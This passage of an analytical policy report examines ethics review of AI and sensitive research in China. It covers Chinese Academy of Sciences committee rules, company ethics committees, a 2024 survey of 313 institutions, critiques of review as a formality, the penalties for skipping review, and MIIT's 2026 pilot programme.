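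The academy requires ethics review before projects in sensitive areas start, and the department that approves a project must ask applicants for proof of review when they apply. This ties review to funding, a link that neither Alibaba nor SenseTime describes. The rule is addressed to the academy's own departments and units, so it doesn't by itself determine what outside funders ask for.

The committee generally decides by vote at a meeting. Applicants who disagree can appeal first to that committee and then to the academy's central ethics committee, though the national measures provide only for the first appeal. For projects on the national high-risk list, the central committee also organises experts to check the local decision.

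Each unit must register its committee with the central committee and submit the members' CVs, the charter and the working rules. The central committee can return an incomplete or unsuitable application with reasons. It publishes accepted registrations on its website, and they expire after three years. A unit without a registered committee can't take on sensitive projects. The state platform's user manual doesn't describe a comparable check by officials.

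The academy can also enforce these rules through existing channels. It treats ethics violations as research misconduct. These include hiding information about an ethics review when applying for a project or submitting a paper. Its Party inspectors must make ethics supervision a priority when they visit a unit.

#### A separate panel for AI?

The academy lets each unit decide whether to send AI projects to a dedicated panel or to a committee set up for medical and animal research. The opinions require each unit to have a committee, which it can name as it likes, and don't mention separate panels. Four of the nine sensitive areas mainly concern human samples, laboratory animals, pathogens or synthetic life, and none of the nine mentions algorithms. A university with a long-standing medical committee could apparently give it the AI projects as well.

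Since March 2026, a university's ethics committee has needed AI specialists to review AI work. A university could meet this requirement by adding a few members or by setting up a second panel. The choice matters because experience reviewing informed consent and animal welfare does not prepare members well to judge training data or whether a user can override a system. A university's charter and membership list would show which option it chose.

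### Which committees advise and which review?

All of these bodies, or the orders creating them, predate the 2023 Measures. They differ more in what they do with a single project.

| Body | Start | Membership disclosed | Role in single projects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SenseTime | January 2020 | Four executives and two outsiders in 2022 | Ethics staff can block a launch; the committee sets policy and takes major decisions |
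| Megvii | By 2021 | A published list, which one listed member disputed | Recommendations to the board |
| Alibaba | 2022 | Technology chief, seven outsiders and other staff at the launch | Mainly principles at first; review rules for the group by March 2026 |
| Units of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Required from October 2022, though some already existed | Filed with the academy | Committee votes on sensitive projects before they start |

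The companies began with general principles and added procedures later, while the academy had procedures from the start. This is probably because the companies were responding to public concern about AI, while the academy was carrying out a Party document. In 2020 no rule required SenseTime to review anything, and technology companies normally responded to such concern with a statement of principles. The academy already had departments that approved projects and investigated misconduct.

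The academy's committees also have stronger official backing. A researcher there who skips review risks losing a project, and a unit that neglects its committee can lose its registration. SenseTime's committee is chaired by a vice-president, and Alibaba's was first headed by the chief technology officer. Their seniority helps when the committee may have to refuse a colleague's product, if they are willing to use it. But executives also have a stake in the company's products, and neither company has described what happens when that stake conflicts with the committee's work.

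The academy publishes the names of registered committees. Each committee's annual report is due to the central ethics committee by 31 January, but the opinions don't require anyone to publish these reports or the number of projects refused.

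## Is the review carried out in substance or only on paper?

A committee can meet, keep minutes and submit its annual report without changing a single project. The clearest sign of real review would be a record of projects that committees rejected, or that teams redesigned because a committee objected. It also matters whether members are qualified and free to vote against their employer's wishes, whether anyone reviews projects again after approval, and whether skipping review has consequences.

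Refusals are the hardest of these to find out about. Alibaba and SenseTime publish no figures for them, and Chongqing's annual form has no field for them. Most of the available evidence covers only whether committees exist and how large they are.

### A survey of 313 institutions

The best figures come from Xia, Wang and Ge's *创新主体科技伦理治理能力建设*, published in a Chinese medical ethics journal in January 2026. An institute of the China Association for Science and Technology, one of the ten bodies that issued the 2023 Measures, commissioned the study. A state biotechnology centre ran the online questionnaire from May to July 2024, with one form per institution, and received 386 forms. The researchers removed duplicates and institutions working outside fields such as medicine, life sciences and AI, which left 313 institutions in 29 provincial-level regions.

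| | Medical institutions | Universities | Research institutes | Companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number in the survey | 53 | 99 | 72 | 89 |
| Had some ethics rules | 100% | 94.9% | 86.1% | 52.8% |
| Had an ethics committee | 100% | 86.9% | 77.8% | 19.1% |
| Committees with fewer than seven members | None | 10 of 86 | 9 of 56 | 13 of 17 |
| Said they monitored ethical risk | 53 | 93 | 64 | 67 |
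| Had discussed ethics governance with professional or social associations | 25 | 21 | 8 | 1 |

Only 17 of the 89 companies had a committee, and 13 of those committees had fewer than the legal minimum of seven members, so four companies, or about 4%, had a committee of the required size. Companies' ethics rules were mostly operating rules for work with human subjects or laboratory animals. These companies generally lacked rules for running a committee, reviewing a project from start to finish or responding to emergencies.

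Xia and colleagues also found that committees at universities, research institutes and companies had too few members with a background in ethics, law or sociology. During field visits, some institutions complained of a shortage of trained reviewers, inconsistent standards, opaque procedures and gaps in follow-up.

The companies' answers on risk look much better. Of the 89 companies, 67 said they had a mechanism for monitoring ethical risk, and 84 said they actively assessed the risks of their research. At least 50 companies without a committee therefore claimed to monitor ethical risk, as did at least 20 without any ethics rules.

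These answers may be true, since the survey counted adverse-event reporting and regular self-inspection as monitoring, and a drug developer needs both anyway. But an adverse-event report comes after something has gone wrong, and the researchers criticise existing monitoring for relying on tracking and reports after the fact. The committee figures are probably more reliable, since a company gains nothing by saying it has no committee.

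About 82% of the institutions had offered ethics training, mostly through expert talks, the study of official documents and internal publicity, but more than three in ten companies had never offered any. In all four groups, the training lacked practice in reviewing a project or working through a simulated case, which would help a new committee member most.

#### How far the figures apply to AI companies

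The 19.1% comes from a questionnaire sent to institutions that had worked on national biomedical and population-health research projects since 2016. Most of the companies were probably drug, device or health businesses, so the figure is not an estimate for AI companies. It is hard to say whether it is too high or too low for them. Medicine has had ethics committees for decades, which should make them more common among health companies, but a large AI company has a legal department that could set up a committee in weeks, and a small biotechnology firm may have no such department.

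The institutions also reported on themselves. The forms were meant for the heads of ethics committees or of the offices that manage research ethics, who know the subject but have a reason to present their own work well. The institutions answered five to eight months after the 2023 Measures took effect, when some companies may still have been setting up a committee, and almost two years before the 2026 AI Measures.

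A company without a committee may still have had its work reviewed. The 2023 Measures let an organisation commission another organisation's committee, and hospital committees commonly review trials sponsored by drug companies. Xia and colleagues don't report how many of the 72 companies without a committee did this, or how many worked in the "sensitive" areas where Article 4 requires one. They also don't report how many projects were refused or changed. Their figures indicate that many companies lacked basic structures for ethics review in mid-2024, but provide little evidence of how well the existing committees worked.

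### Why critics call the review hollow

The legal scholar Zhao Jingwu (赵) wrote in January 2025 that ethics review in China had in practice become a formality and that the system was often left idle. He blames the rules, which never settled what AI ethics review is for and so left its scope, standards and procedure vague. Reviewers without a clear standard can approve almost anything, and a company has little reason to fear a moral judgement that has no force of its own.

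Zhao therefore wants authorities to consider the review results together with a security risk assessment when deciding what measures to impose on a project. He leaves open whether legal liability would stop reviews from being a formality. It might not, because a company facing punishment for missing paperwork may improve its paperwork without improving the review.

Yang and Du (2025), in *人工智能伦理漂洗现象及其治理*, discuss "ethics washing", in which an organisation uses misleading information to make its conduct look more ethical than it is. They write that many technology companies have set up AI ethics committees, but that reports of how these committees operate or what they achieve are rare, and that people fear some of them are only for show. They attribute ethics washing partly to the fact that a company knows far more about its product than a regulator or customer does, and that checking its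 claims is expensive.

This is a plausible account of the incentives, but it is weak evidence about Chinese committees because the companies Yang and Du name, including Google, Microsoft and Facebook, are American. Yang and Du also expect ethics review to narrow the information gap between companies and regulators as the practice matures, so they don't treat all of it as merely for show.

The China Center for Information Industry Development, a think tank under MIIT, has used similar language. Its *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究* (2025) lists formalistic ethics review among the causes of the risk that people lose control of AI. The only example given is that reviews pay too little attention to the erosion of human agency, and no company or committee is named. Still, the center supports MIIT's work on ethics, which suggests that concern about empty review had reached official circles a year before the AI Measures.

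The think tank also spoke to more than ten AI companies, including Huawei, Tencent, 360, JD and Kuaishou. These interviews are the closest thing to an AI-specific survey. The companies wanted regulation that distinguishes between uses and levels of risk, clearer definitions, and better coordination between overlapping rules. Two of their specific complaints were about what counts as a service with "public opinion attributes" for filing purposes and how algorithm filing relates to the filing of large models. Ethics committees don't appear in the summary of their requests. This may be because the committees worked smoothly, or because the duty required almost nothing of the companies and so gave them little to say about it.

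### Should more companies have to set one up?

Zhao proposes a narrower requirement for committees than for review. He would separate general ethics committees from review committees and require review committees only for sensitive research. Review itself would apply in three situations: new ways of using AI, projects with unusually serious ethical risks, and the work of high-tech companies that act as gatekeepers. The third depends on the company's position as well as its research topic, so a dominant platform might face review of a project that looked harmless.

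The main argument for a wider duty is that companies decide for themselves whether their work is sensitive. Those least interested in ethics are likely to say it isn't, and without a committee nobody inside the company has the job of questioning that. General-purpose models make the problem worse because their developers can't foresee every use. Xia and colleagues favour building up committees in all four kinds of institution, but want supervision to vary with risk.

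The 2026 rules probably didn't extend the committee duty to every company working on AI, because the final text still ties it to Article 4. Some readers think the rules already moved in that direction, and AI Safety China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, a newsletter issue from the consultancy Concordia AI, points out that the final AI Measures dropped the draft's softer wording on committees.

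The survey gives Zhao's side some support. If 13 of 17 company committees can't fill seven seats, requiring hundreds more companies to set one up would probably produce many committees that exist only on paper. A wide duty to submit risky projects, with service centres for companies that can't run a good committee, avoids part of this problem. But much then depends on how good the centres are, and the AI Measures only created them in March 2026.

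### What happens to those who skip review?

The 2023 Measures list violations but set no fines. An organisation breaks the rules if it obtains approval by deceit, starts work without approval, goes beyond what the committee approved or obstructs a review. The competent authority then has to punish it under other laws and regulations, and civil or criminal liability can follow.

The most direct of these laws is the Science and Technology Progress Law, whose Article 112 lets authorities order an organisation to correct research that violates ethics. If the project has public money or has produced illegal gains, they can also end it, recover the money and confiscate the gains. In serious cases they can publicise the violation and bar the offender from publicly funded research for a time. These are heavy penalties for a university laboratory, but a company that trains a model with its own money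 has no grant to lose and may not care about a ban on public funding.

Data law has larger penalties. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, a serious violation can cost a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its previous year's turnover. But these penalties are for misusing personal data, so a company that skipped ethics review but handled its data properly would not face them.

Online platforms face more specific sanctions under the rules on recommendation algorithms, which require a system for ethics review. Authorities can issue a warning and order the company to correct the fault. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend updates to the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. A large platform can easily afford the fine, so the suspension is the stronger deterrent.

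Official investigators found that He Jiankui, the scientist in the genome-editing case, had used a forged ethics approval. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison, but for practising medicine illegally. An AI developer who forged an approval would not be breaking that law, so prosecutors would have to find another offence that applied.

It is unclear whether any authority has punished a company for skipping an AI ethics review. During field visits by Xia and colleagues, some institutions said that the mechanisms for holding violators to account were still inadequate, but this was a general complaint from the early months of the 2023 Measures, not a count of cases. A ministry could also respond to a violation by ordering a correction without making it public.

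Registration totals would at least show how many organisations take the duty seriously enough to report a committee, but Shanghai's registration notice gives no total for the city, and no national total appears to be public. Interpreting a total would also require knowing how many organisations Article 4 covers. For example, 1,000 registered company committees would be most of those required if 1,200 companies needed one, but only 5% if 20,000 did.

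### The 2026 pilot

On 9 May 2026, seven weeks after the AI Measures took effect, MIIT announced a pilot to put them into practice in provinces with national AI pilot zones. Xinhua reported that the official reason was growing ethical risks, including algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence on AI. *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务先导计划启动* (周, 2026) describes the pilot's aim as getting the AI Measures working in some cities first.

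The fullest account is SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*. Each province was to nominate one or two cities and submit a plan by 20 May, and the programme would run from 1 June to 30 November. The work had four parts:

- provinces would refine their review rules, and cities would coordinate their departments;
- cities would set up ethics committees and service centres;
- organisations would try out the review procedure on real AI projects, and provinces would arrange expert re-examination of high-risk ones;
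- central, provincial and city authorities would share information and warnings about risks.

The AI Measures already required companies and research institutions to carry out reviews when the pilot programme was introduced, and the pilot was mainly a way to test how that requirement would work. MLex's *China to start pilot AI-ethics review across key industries in June* (2026) instead describes the programme itself as requiring the reviews.

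Its targets included more than five technical standards, a database of ethics risk cases and at least three expert re-examinations. A minimum of three re-examinations in six months is very low. Officials may have expected few projects on the high-risk list, or expected most of them to use the exemption for services that already need filing. They may also have set a target that every province could meet.

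MIIT planned to check progress every month and track the number of ethics reviews. The best-performing regions would receive publicity, favourable policies and funding, which gives local officials a reason to find companies willing to take part and to maximise whatever MIIT counts. As SESEC describes the targets, a city could meet them all without any committee refusing a project or asking for a significant change.

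There has been little official news since the launch. On 26 August, vice-minister Xin Guobin told a press conference that MIIT was organising AI ethics review in multiple cities, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). Neither that report nor a longer Chinese one, 胡's *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查与服务实践* (2026), names the cities or gives the number of reviews. The cities were due to submit their summary reports after the pilot ended on 30 November, so the lack of published results in early December is not yet a bad sign.

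The pilot is evidence of both earlier weakness in ethics review and a new effort to strengthen it. More than four years after the 2022 Opinions asked organisations to set up committees, MIIT still wanted local authorities to guide their creation, and the provinces still needed more detailed rules. This fits the survey's picture of companies that lacked the basic structures for review. But the AI Measures had introduced service centres and a new procedure only weeks before, and China commonly tries out new policies in selected places, so the pilot does not prove that all earlier review existed only on paper.

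AI Safety China reports that two state standards and research institutes also plan standards for risk assessment, committees and reviewers' skills, which could answer part of Zhao's complaint about vagueness. 央视新闻 (2026), the state broadcaster's news service, reported in *伦理协同规则 中国人工智能治理走在最前沿* that developers released a new version of Yijian, an automated ethics review system, in July 2026. The system now covers AI research, especially medical uses. Such software could help an inexperienced committee notice problems, but a careless committee could also use it to produce convincing files more quickly.

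In the pilot's last week, scholars founded a national society for science and technology ethics at Fudan University in Shanghai. The 2022 Opinions had called for such a society (新华社, 2026, *推动科技向上向善 中国科技伦理学会成立*). At its first conference, Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, said the field lacked action rather than consensus. *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理* (刘, 2026) reports that she blamed principles that come without concrete measures of whether anyone has met them. She was speaking about research ethics in general, but Zhao had made a similar complaint about AI review almost two years earlier.
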